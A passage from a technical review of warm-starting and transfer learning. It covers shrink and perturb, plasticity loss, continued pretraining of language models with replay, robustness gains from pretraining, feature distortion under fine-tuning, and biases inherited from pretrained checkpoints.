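The gap was smaller when the first stage already had most of the data. When the data arrived 1,000 images at a time and the model trained to convergence after each addition, the gap grew with every addition.

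### Fixes that failed

Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates across the stages of training. Some warm-started networks matched those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with the checkpoint's. Training had mostly overwritten the checkpoint, so starting from it brought no benefit.

Stopping the first stage early did not help much, because a few epochs (passes over the data) on half the images were enough to lower the final accuracy. Penalties on large weights or overconfident answers raised accuracy in some cases, but the warm-started network still did worse than the one trained from scratch. With the strongest weight penalty, the warm-started network scored 63.9% and the scratch network 72.7%. Adding random noise to the checkpoint nearly closed the gap at the highest noise level,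 where the scores were 54.4% and 55.2%, but training then took 165 minutes, compared with 34 from scratch.

To close the gap between a warm start and a fresh start, a fix has to help the warm start more. In a later test, *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) trained ResNet-18 on a tenth of the data for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the warm-started network's accuracy by 10.9 points and the fresh network's by 10.1, so the gap narrowed by only 0.8 points.

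### Shrink and perturb

The remedy that worked for Ash and Adams changes the checkpoint before the second stage begins:

1. Multiply every old weight by the same factor λ, between 0 and 1.
2. Add a little noise, taken from a scaled-down set of fresh random weights.
3. Train on all the data as usual.

In symbols, θ_new = λθ_old + p, where p is the noise. With λ = 1 and no noise, the result is an ordinary warm start, and with λ = 0, only the random weights remain.

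Ash and Adams think shrinking the weights works by balancing the gradients from old and new examples. A converged network is almost certain of the right answer on the old images, so they produce almost no gradient. The new images it gets wrong produce large gradients, which dominate the next training steps. Shrinking the weights makes the network less certain without changing its answers. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λᴸ.

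In an invented case with two possible answers, three layers and λ = 0.6, scores shrink to 0.216 of their original size. Before shrinking, the right answer scores 10 points above the wrong one on an old image and 10 points below it on a new image. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score equals the probability given to the wrong answer, which is 0.00005 for the old image and 0.99995 for the new one, a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. After shrinking, the score differences are 2.16 points, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.90, and the ratio is about 9 to 1. The network still gives the same answer to each image, but both images now have a noticeable effect on training.

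With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, ResNets that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images matched the accuracy of ResNets retrained from scratch after each batch arrived, and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than training from scratch. Shrinking only the last layer did not work.

When the two stages used different image sets, an ordinary warm start was often better than a fresh start if the second set was small and worse if it was large. The size at which this reversed was hard to predict. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the warm and fresh starts.

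Its benefit varied with network size in the warm-start tests of *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025). It sometimes beat training from scratch on VGG-16, a large image network, but brought only marginal gains on smaller ones. Weight penalties showed the opposite pattern.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Many networks normalise the signals between layers, so multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The effect of a training step then depends on its size relative to the weights. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the effective learning rate is η/‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, so the same η has less and less effect. Shrinking them to 0.6 of their size multiplies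 the effective rate by about 2.8, which makes it easier for training to leave the region around the checkpoint.

They tested this by training on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70. They held the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again at the switch. Final accuracy was then the same regardless of the first subset, and the internal features changed more in the second stage, as in rich rather than lazy training. The full benefit required both fixing the size of the weights and raising the learning rate.

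The two explanations are compatible, because shrinking the weights changes both the balance of gradients and the effective learning rate. The result also doesn't contradict the failed search over learning rates. Some settings in that search closed the gap too, but Ash and Adams also wanted to save training time, whereas Lyle and colleagues gave every network the same second stage.

### Loss of plasticity

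When a company updates a model every week, the damage from repeated restarts may build up. Loss of plasticity means that a network becomes worse at learning from new data. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned before. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) distinguishes between losing the ability to fit new training data and losing the ability to generalise from it. The warm-started ResNets had lost some of their ability to generalise, but none of their ability to fit new training data.

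As Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) recount in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) used tasks built from handwritten digits and found that plasticity tends to decline after long training on changing data, and sooner in small networks. Several mechanisms could be responsible:

- The weights grow, so each step changes them relatively less.
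- Some units become dormant. Their output is close to zero whatever the input, and they contribute little to the next layer.
- The loss surface changes shape. Its curvature measures how fast the slopes change as the weights move.

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) linked the loss of plasticity to changes in the curvature of the loss surface and found that it often occurred without any units stuck at an extreme output. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) proposed more specifically that networks lose plasticity because training leaves the loss surface curved in fewer directions. On three image datasets, this reduction coincided with the loss of plasticity, whereas each earlier explanation failed in at least some settings. The correlation does not establish causation,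 though penalties that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature.

### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. They trained eight GPT-style models, with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then repeated the cycle. Each time a language came up, the models trained on 5 billion tokens of new text. After every cycle, they copied each model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded it. They measured the area under the copy's Vietnamese loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster.

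Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. Before that, the practice on other languages had helped: the largest model's area first fell by more than 1.5%. The team fitted the onset with

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by about 77%. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. For a model the size of Olmo 3 32B it gives roughly 32 trillion, over five times that model's pretraining. This last figure is an extrapolation to a model a hundred times larger than any in the experiment, so it is weak evidence that today's large models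 are safe.

Three small models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the decline. The model with 27 million weights did decline more slowly on the mixture than under the changing schedule. Raising the learning rate again by restarting its warm-up at every change of language did not prevent the decline.

None of the usual mechanisms explained the decline. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, which declined most severely of the three the team examined closely, the share of dormant units stopped rising early. The average size of the weights did not consistently follow the decline either.

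Other experiments measure how much a longer first stage limits what a second stage can add. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models of up to a billion weights on web text and continued on code or mathematics, in a study of more than 450 runs. Their results fit the formula

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where L is the final loss on the second dataset, D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage gives a better start, through the term D₁^(−α₁). It also makes the loss fall more slowly with each additional token of the second stage, through the term α₃ log D₁.

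The effect was stronger when they enlarged the model between the stages. They doubled the size of a half-billion-parameter model by copying its layers and compared it with a model of the same final size trained from scratch. The enlarged model was better after a short second stage, but with enough tokens the model trained from scratch overtook it. They did not show that this happens in plain continued pretraining, without enlarging the model. The formula also predicts that a checkpoint with less pretraining will eventually do better than one with more, but noise hid any such effect even in very long runs.

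Starting from a checkpoint that has lost some ability to learn can still be better than training from scratch. *FIRE* (2026) continued the pretraining of a small GPT model from checkpoints saved at different times. The loss after the second phase was higher when the first phase had been longer, but resetting all the weights did no better than continuing from the checkpoint. Together with the evidence that very long pretraining can make models harder to fine-tune, this suggests that language models do lose plasticity, but that the loss rarely cancels the benefit of pretraining.

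### How long the initial weights matter

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied a simpler property of the start, the overall size of the random initial weights. They use the term "initialisation memory" for how much the finished network depends on this size. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 25 initial scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds each. The table shows the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales, for batches of 128 images.

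| Training settings | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

In the first row, the networks scored 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest, although all of them fit more than 99.5% of the training images. Near-perfect training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the starting point still matters, and so is the number of epochs.

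Das and colleagues propose three running totals as better measures of training time. With η as the learning rate, the total is the sum of η² over all steps divided by b for SGD with batch size b, λ times the sum of η for a weight penalty of strength λ, and the sum of η for Adam and similar optimisers. The starting checkpoint's influence fades once the relevant total is large enough. In the first row of the table the total is 0.0007, and even 5,000 epochs bring it to only 0.012. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight penalty of 0.001 gave a total of 0.94 and left a difference of 17.4 points, while a penalty of 0.005 gave a total of 4.7 and left a difference of less than one point.

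The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Gradient descent in very small steps never changes a² − b², so this quantity keeps its starting value. Weight decay shrinks it, and so do larger steps on random batches. In the three-weight network with the shared weight u, the quantity u² − a² was 0 for checkpoint A and 3.75 for checkpoint B, and fine-tuning in small steps left both values unchanged for the same reason. Strong weight decay during fine-tuning would have made the two fine-tuned models more alike.

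The standard recipe, which left no trace of the initial scale, produced the study's best accuracy, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple solutions that matters in practice comes from training rather than the random initial weights. This qualifies the finding by Mingard and colleagues that most of this preference exists before training.

These timescales can't be applied directly to pretrained checkpoints, which differ from random weights in far more than size. Ash and Adams ran SGD with the same low learning rate and batch size as the first row of the table, so it is unsurprising that the starting weights had a lasting effect in those runs. But their ResNet also lost 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 with Adam, which removes most of the dependence on initial scale. Settings that remove the effect of the old weights' size may still preserve much of what the network learned.

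### Continued pretraining of language models

Pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, often a tenth of its peak. If training continues at that rate, the model changes slowly. Re-warming means raising the rate again at the start of the new stage and then lowering it as before.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, modelled their experiment on that of Ash and Adams. They took a model with 410 million weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English collection, and continued training it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. When they re-warmed the learning rate, the model reached a lower loss on SlimPajama than one trained on SlimPajama from scratch. A higher peak learning rate improved the loss on the new text and worsened it on the old. When they held the learning rate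 constant instead, the continued model led early, but the model trained from scratch was ahead after 200 billion tokens.

Re-warming the learning rate did harm even without a change of data. When the team continued training on the Pile this way, the loss on the Pile rose and did not recover within 50 billion tokens. They also tried earlier checkpoints, in case a less finished model would adapt better, but the last one worked best. They saw no loss of plasticity. This agrees with the later formula, which puts the onset for a model of this size at more than 600 billion tokens.

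This comparison differed slightly from Ash and Adams's because the model trained from scratch never saw the Pile. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, added the missing baseline, a model trained from scratch on both datasets together. They also used replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new training stage. Each replayed token replaced a new one, so replay required no extra computation.

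| Model and new data | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405M, German web text | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | From scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
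| 10B, SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | From scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

All the continued runs used re-warming. With replay, their average loss equalled that of full retraining or came within 0.02 of it. The new stage used 300 billion tokens for SlimPajama, compared with 600 billion for full retraining, and 200 billion for German, compared with 500 billion. This saves compute only if the developer already has the checkpoint, since the two stages together use as many tokens as one run on all the data.

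Replaying even a little old data reduced forgetting. After German training, the Pile loss was 2.83 with 1% replay and 3.56 without it, while the German loss was only 0.01 higher with replay. Without replay, the larger model forgot slightly less than the smaller one, but replay helped both about equally.

Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed keeping the learning rate high and constant between datasets and lowering it only to produce a finished model. The next stage can then start from a checkpoint saved before the rate was lowered, which avoids the damage from re-warming. They point to DeepSeek's developers, who continued from such a checkpoint for 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model wrote much better code and kept most of its general language ability.

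*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses the same recipe in a midtraining stage that prepares models to act as agents, with 20% replay and a higher learning rate than at the end of pretraining. After 65 billion tokens, a model called N-3.5 Super scored within 1.2 points of its starting checkpoint on knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense. Increasing replay to 40% brought no clear benefit, and raising the learning rate too far harmed general abilities even with replay. *When to Review* (2026) proposes scheduling each replayed text individually, as with flashcards, because models forget some examples much faster than others.

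### Why the two sets of results differ

The image networks had converged before the restart, after many passes over a small dataset. The language models had seen most of their text only once, and a loss of 2.17 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Old text therefore still produced large gradients, so the imbalance that shrink and perturb corrects was probably much smaller than in the image networks. Convergence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ash and Adams found damage after only a few epochs of initial training.

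The learning rate matters for both language models and image networks. Gupta and colleagues' language model eventually fell behind training from scratch when the learning rate was not re-warmed, much as the image networks had. Lyle and colleagues closed the gap between warm-started image networks and those trained from scratch by using a higher effective learning rate. These results are the best evidence that the two literatures describe the same phenomenon under different settings.

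The studies also measure different things. Ash and Adams compared accuracy on new images between networks that had already fit their training images perfectly, so any difference had to come from generalisation. When a model makes a single pass over a huge text collection, nearly every batch is new to it, so there is much less room for a gap between training and test performance. The continued-pretraining studies mainly tested whether the model could reach a low loss on two known kinds of text, and were not designed to find differences on unfamiliar inputs.

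Nobody has yet varied the number of passes over the data, convergence and learning rate one at a time in a single large language model, so it is unclear how much each affects the warm-start gap. It is also unclear whether the gap would return if developers repeated their data many times.

Models with equal loss can also behave differently. In the German experiment, continued training and full retraining both reached an average loss of 1.75, but the continued model was better at German and worse on the Pile. Ibrahim and colleagues did find similar scores on standard benchmarks, but they tested the models before any post-training, so their results do not show whether the two kinds of model would respond alike to the same fine-tuning.

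Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, show that loss can be a misleading guide to how well a checkpoint fine-tunes. Weight decay shrinks the weights continuously during training, much like the first step of shrink and perturb. The researchers pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including safety training. Models pretrained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 generally performed better after fine-tuning.

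In the longest-trained group, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the two models with higher losses did noticeably better on average, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss would have picked the worst of the three for fine-tuning. The groups were small, and Han and colleagues caution that lower loss may matter more in very large runs.

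## Transfer experiments: features, robustness and faults taken over from a pretrained model

Most of the comparisons so far used similar tasks in both stages of training. In transfer learning, fine-tuning adapts a network to a different task, often with much less data than it first learned from. The control is again a network trained from scratch on the new task.

Most of the controlled experiments date from 2014 to 2024 and use image networks, typically pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. These networks are small by current standards, but researchers can easily train a control network from scratch. Nobody could train a useful chatbot from random weights on its post-training examples alone, so newer studies of language models rely on less direct comparisons.

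### Feature reuse and the shuffling test

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes how the first layer of an image network learns to detect edges and patches of colour whatever the task, while the last layers learn features specific to the task. Networks that started with copied layers generalised better, even after fine-tuning.

Pretraining is usually said to help because the new task reuses the old features. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether this accounts for the whole benefit. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on four sets of 50,000 images: photographs, clipart and quick sketches of everyday objects, and chest X-rays. On all four, the pretrained model trained faster and performed better than one trained from scratch. The gain was largest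 on photographs, which look most like ImageNet. Sketches and X-rays also benefited, though it is hard to see which features learned from photographs would help with an X-ray.

They then cut each image of the new task into equal square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while single-pixel blocks destroy every shape but keep the pixel values. If the benefit of pretraining came only from visual features, it should shrink as the blocks get smaller.

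The pretrained network's relative advantage in accuracy shrank on photographs and clipart but not on sketches. The pretrained network also trained at roughly the same speed at every block size, while the network trained from scratch slowed drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes from what they call low-level statistics, the distribution of pixel values that survives shuffling. The test shows that something other than visual features helps, but it doesn't identify what. The pretrained weights may also have sizes that make training easier.

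### Mistakes and internal features

On clipart, the pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy and the one trained from scratch 57.9%. The table shows the number of test images that two networks got wrong.

| First network, second network | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, scratch | 521 | 2,940 | 3,263 |
| Pretrained, pretrained | 619 | 584 | 3,165 |
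| Scratch, scratch | 787 | 844 | 5,359 |

Neyshabur and colleagues stress that two pretrained networks disagree less than a pretrained network and one trained from scratch. Much of this difference follows from the gap in accuracy. On clipart, the scratch network correctly classified 521 of the images that the pretrained network got wrong, fewer than the 619 that a second pretrained network classified correctly. So pretraining mostly removed mistakes rather than replacing them with new ones. The images that only the pretrained network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those that only the scratch network got wrong included many easy ones.

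The X-rays allow a fairer comparison, because accuracy with and without pretraining differed by only 1 to 3 points. Across the five diagnosed conditions, two pretrained networks disagreed a total of 13,093 times, two networks trained from scratch 16,207 times, and one network of each kind 16,750 times. These figures come from one pair of each type, but they suggest that a shared checkpoint makes fine-tuned networks' answers more alike.

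The networks' internal features differ far more than their answers. The team used a similarity measure that is 1 when two layers respond to a set of images in the same pattern and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. In the first layer, on X-rays, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.67, a fine-tuned network and its checkpoint scored 0.62, and a fine-tuned network and a scratch network scored 0.004. By the last group of layers, the fine-tuned network was no more similar to its checkpoint (0.05) than to the scratch network (0.08). But on clipart, the last group stayed fairly close to the checkpoint (0.50), so the depth at which the network stops reusing features and learns new ones depends on the task.

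*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that networks begin to adapt in earlier layers when they have more training examples. The weights generally stayed close to their starting values, and they stayed closest where transfer helped most. Neyshabur and colleagues found that their fine-tuned networks also ended up close to one another, apparently in the same loss basin.

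### Fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints

The last pretraining checkpoint need not be the best one to fine-tune from. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from checkpoints taken throughout an ImageNet pretraining run. Later checkpoints were generally better, but the gain in training speed began to level off after about 10 epochs of pretraining. Final accuracy on photographs and clipart kept rising until about epoch 60, while on sketches it stopped improving at about epoch 10.

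ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, but fine-tuning from the checkpoint just before a jump worked about as well as fine-tuning from the one just after it. A developer who compared these checkpoints by ImageNet accuracy would have overestimated how much the choice mattered for the new task. This fits later results from Munn and Wei, and from Han and colleagues, in which pretraining loss did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning.

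### When training from scratch catches up

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), the accuracy advantage from pre-training disappeared with enough data and training time. The task was to find and outline objects in COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100, for training runs of 180,000 to 540,000 steps.

| Steps | 180,000 | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
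|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| From an ImageNet checkpoint | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

Comparing the two only after the shortest run would suggest that pretraining adds 3.5 points. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the pretrained network has already trained for a long time on ImageNet.

With 10,000 COCO images, the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch still scored almost the same, at 26.0 and 25.9. With 3,500 images they scored 16.0 and 9.3, and with 1,000 they scored 9.9 and 3.5. At 1,000 images, the scratch network fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one but generalised worse, and better settings raised its score only to 5.4. Factors other than the number of images also matter, since training from scratch also fell short on PASCAL VOC (77.6 against 82.7), which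 has 15,000 images but fewer objects per image and fewer kinds of object.

Ash and Adams had also found that starting from a model trained on different data helps most when the new dataset is small. Given these results, longer training from scratch might have closed some of the 16-point gap on clipart, where Neyshabur and colleagues trained both networks for 100 epochs.

### Robustness and confidence

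A pretrained network and one trained from scratch may differ in other ways even when their accuracy is equal. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) responded to He and colleagues by testing how well networks handle bad data and estimate their own uncertainty. They pretrained networks on downsized ImageNet images and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each cell shows the result from scratch, then the result with pretraining.

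| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when some training labels are wrong, in % | 28.7 / 15.9 | 55.4 / 39.1 |
| Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in points | 6.4 / 2.9 | 13.3 / 3.6 |
| Telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones (50 is chance) | 91.5 / 94.5 | 69.4 / 83.1 |
| Accuracy on adversarial images, in % | 45.8 / 57.4 | 24.3 / 33.5 |

Pretraining helps with wrong labels partly because it shortens training. A network trained for long enough on wrong labels memorises them, and the pretrained network needed only 10 epochs, while the scratch network had 100. The shorter training is still an advantage of the checkpoint, since a network with random weights can't learn the task in 10 epochs. But the gain doesn't mean that the pretrained features themselves resist wrong labels.

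The team also made some classes much rarer than others. Pretraining cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 23.7% to 8.0% with the strongest imbalance and from 15.8% to 7.2% with the mildest, so over half of the gain in the first case was unrelated to imbalance.

Adversarial images contain tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. The networks in the last row of the table were all trained on such images during CIFAR training, and the pretrained ones were also trained on them during pretraining. Ordinary pretraining brought no substantial gain on this test, so the checkpoint passed on this kind of robustness only when pretraining had included adversarial images. The pretraining images didn't have to show the same objects as CIFAR-10, since removing the related ImageNet classes lowered the score by only about one point.

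### Which changes in the data a pretrained start helps with

A network may be used on data that differs from its fine-tuning data. Starting from a pretrained model helps with some of these differences and not with others, and *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes a rule for telling them apart. The paper first proves the rule for logistic regression with more weights than the data can determine. There, as with the nearest exact fit, the starting weights affect predictions only on inputs that are not combinations of the training inputs.

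Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. It will probably use the background as a clue. If the proportions are reversed in later use, every picture still resembles something in the training data, so the rule predicts that pretraining won't help. If all the training photographs were taken during the day and the later ones at night, the network has to extrapolate. Features from a checkpoint pretrained on both day and night photographs could help.

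To test the rule, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness. For networks trained from scratch, accuracy on familiar data usually predicts accuracy on changed data. Effective robustness is the number of points by which another network's accuracy on changed data exceeds that prediction. This prevents a network from looking robust merely because it is more accurate overall.

The experiments used four altered versions of ImageNet. Two changed the data without adding anything new, either by breaking the match between a colour tint and the label or by changing how often each class appeared. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness to these changes. In the other two, the changed images had tints never seen in fine-tuning or were upside down, and pretrained networks did much better than the trend for networks trained from scratch.

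Results on existing test sets were similar. Of 55 pretrained networks, the largest with a billion weights, none gained more than 1.8 points on a test set that closely resembles ImageNet, but some gained a great deal on sketches of the same objects. Gains were larger on the sketches that looked least like ImageNet photographs.

The rule suggests a way to avoid bias with little data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so a network can partly infer hair colour from gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained to match images with captions. Fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave it little robustness beyond the trend for networks trained from scratch. When they instead fine-tuned CLIP on 64 pictures of women, pairing each original photograph with a copy in which they had changed only the hair colour, the network was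 accurate and worked much better for the groups CelebA underrepresents. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs also avoided the bias, but needed many more pictures to become accurate.

The rule is less strict than the theorem because a dataset with a strong bias usually contains a few counterexamples, such as blond men, and a pretrained model may generalise better from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this to explain why, in earlier work on text, pretraining had reduced reliance on misleading clues.

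Recent medical results fit the rule. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained networks on three-dimensional scans. When fine-tuned on only ten cases, these networks outlined structures more accurately than networks trained from scratch, by an average of 3 points on a 100-point measure of overlap. Pretraining also helped when the test scans came from other hospitals and scanners, a change that requires extrapolation.

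### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can damage features in a checkpoint that would have worked well on new data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with training only the last layer. Their explanation of the damage works in a very small network.

Let the network compute v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and let the correct output be x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced the perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new output weight v starts at zero. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is zero.

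If only v is trained, it rises to 1 and the network is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning raises both v and b₁, but b₂ does not change because x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example. With small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network is correct on the fine-tuning examples. But it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 on the new input (0, 1), because v has adjusted to the larger b₁ while b₂ is unchanged.

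The remedy is to train the last layer first and then all the weights. In the example, v reaches 1 in the first stage and no error remains, so the second stage does not change the features. Real features are imperfect, so the second stage can still improve them.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on six image datasets and ten changed versions of them. Their average accuracies, in per cent, were:

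| Method | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed sets, but three of those eight account for most of the 7-point average gap. On one of the three, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clipart and paintings, last-layer training scored 79.7 and full fine-tuning 55.5. Full fine-tuning did better on the remaining two of the ten sets, which most resembled the training data. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because they are less worth preserving.

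Stopping early did not solve the problem. Even when the team used the changed data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, while training only the last layer reached 67.1%. Measurements inside one network provided modest support for the explanation. Features moved by 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on changed ones, and training the last layer first reduced both figures to about 0.001.

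This kind of distortion may be less of a problem for language models. Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage largely to a random or zero output layer, and a language model usually keeps its pretrained output layer during fine-tuning. They tested only image networks, so this is an inference from their theory.

*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes an earlier remedy for CLIP and similar models, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models and keeps much of the benefit of each. Other methods penalise distance from the original weights. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that these methods do not reliably preserve robustness across architectures. This is consistent with the finding by Shachaf and colleagues that distance between weights was a poor guide to behaviour.

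Fine-tuning does not always reduce robustness. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a series of models for microscope images of tissue, and all of them improved in overall rank. Eight of the ten most robust models on one benchmark were fine-tuned versions. Robustness was one aim of this fine-tuning, while Kumar and colleagues trained only for accuracy on the task.

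### Inherited biases

The weights that fine-tuning does not change can also contain faults. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) created such a fault by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, so that a network would learn to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no squares, and counted how often adding a square to an image changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

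The association survived fine-tuning, most strongly when only the last layer was trained and more weakly when the whole network was. More squares in the pretraining data made the original network more sensitive to them but did not do the same to the adapted network, so the flaw was no safer after transfer when the squares had been rare in pretraining.

Salman and colleagues then put the square into the new training data at random, so that it no longer predicted anything. Full fine-tuning on this data removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not, because it left the features that detect the square unchanged. A method that protects pretrained features protects the bad ones along with the good ones, which is why Kumar and colleagues' results favour leaving the features alone while these results favour changing them.

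More natural biases also persisted after fine-tuning. In one test, every dog in the pretraining pictures appeared with a person and no cat did. After fine-tuning on pictures without any people, the network was still highly sensitive to people. In another test, pretraining linked old faces with men and young faces with women. The link persisted after fine-tuning only on women, half of them old and half young, which gave the network no evidence about men.

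The last experiment used ordinary ImageNet networks with no planted bias. These associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls and a mesh pattern with chain-link fences. CIFAR-10 has neither class, but networks fine-tuned on it still changed their predictions when the team laid these shapes over the test images, while networks trained from scratch did not. This is the clearest case of a fault found only in the fine-tuned model.

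Some biases in a fine-tuned model do not come from its checkpoint. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned networks rely slightly less on where things appear in an image than networks trained from scratch. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned several language models to judge the sentiment of Bengali text. Some datasets produced the same bias for or against a gender, religion or nationality regardless of the pretrained model, while with other datasets the direction of the bias was less consistent.

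Some evidence suggests that biases in current language models date from pretraining. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) computed weight changes that reduce stereotyped answers in the base versions of Llama and Mistral. Applying the same changes to the instruction-tuned versions also strongly reduced their bias, with little harm to their language. This supports the claim that instruction tuning left the relevant features of these two models largely where they were, but not the paper's broader conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify biases formed in pretraining.

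*Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, found that a model's original biases also predict its biases after prompting. For gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlations were at least 0.94. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so this is only weak evidence about fine-tuning. A stronger test is to give different checkpoints the same fine-tuning, as researchers have done for cognitive biases.

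### Weaknesses shared by a parent and its descendants

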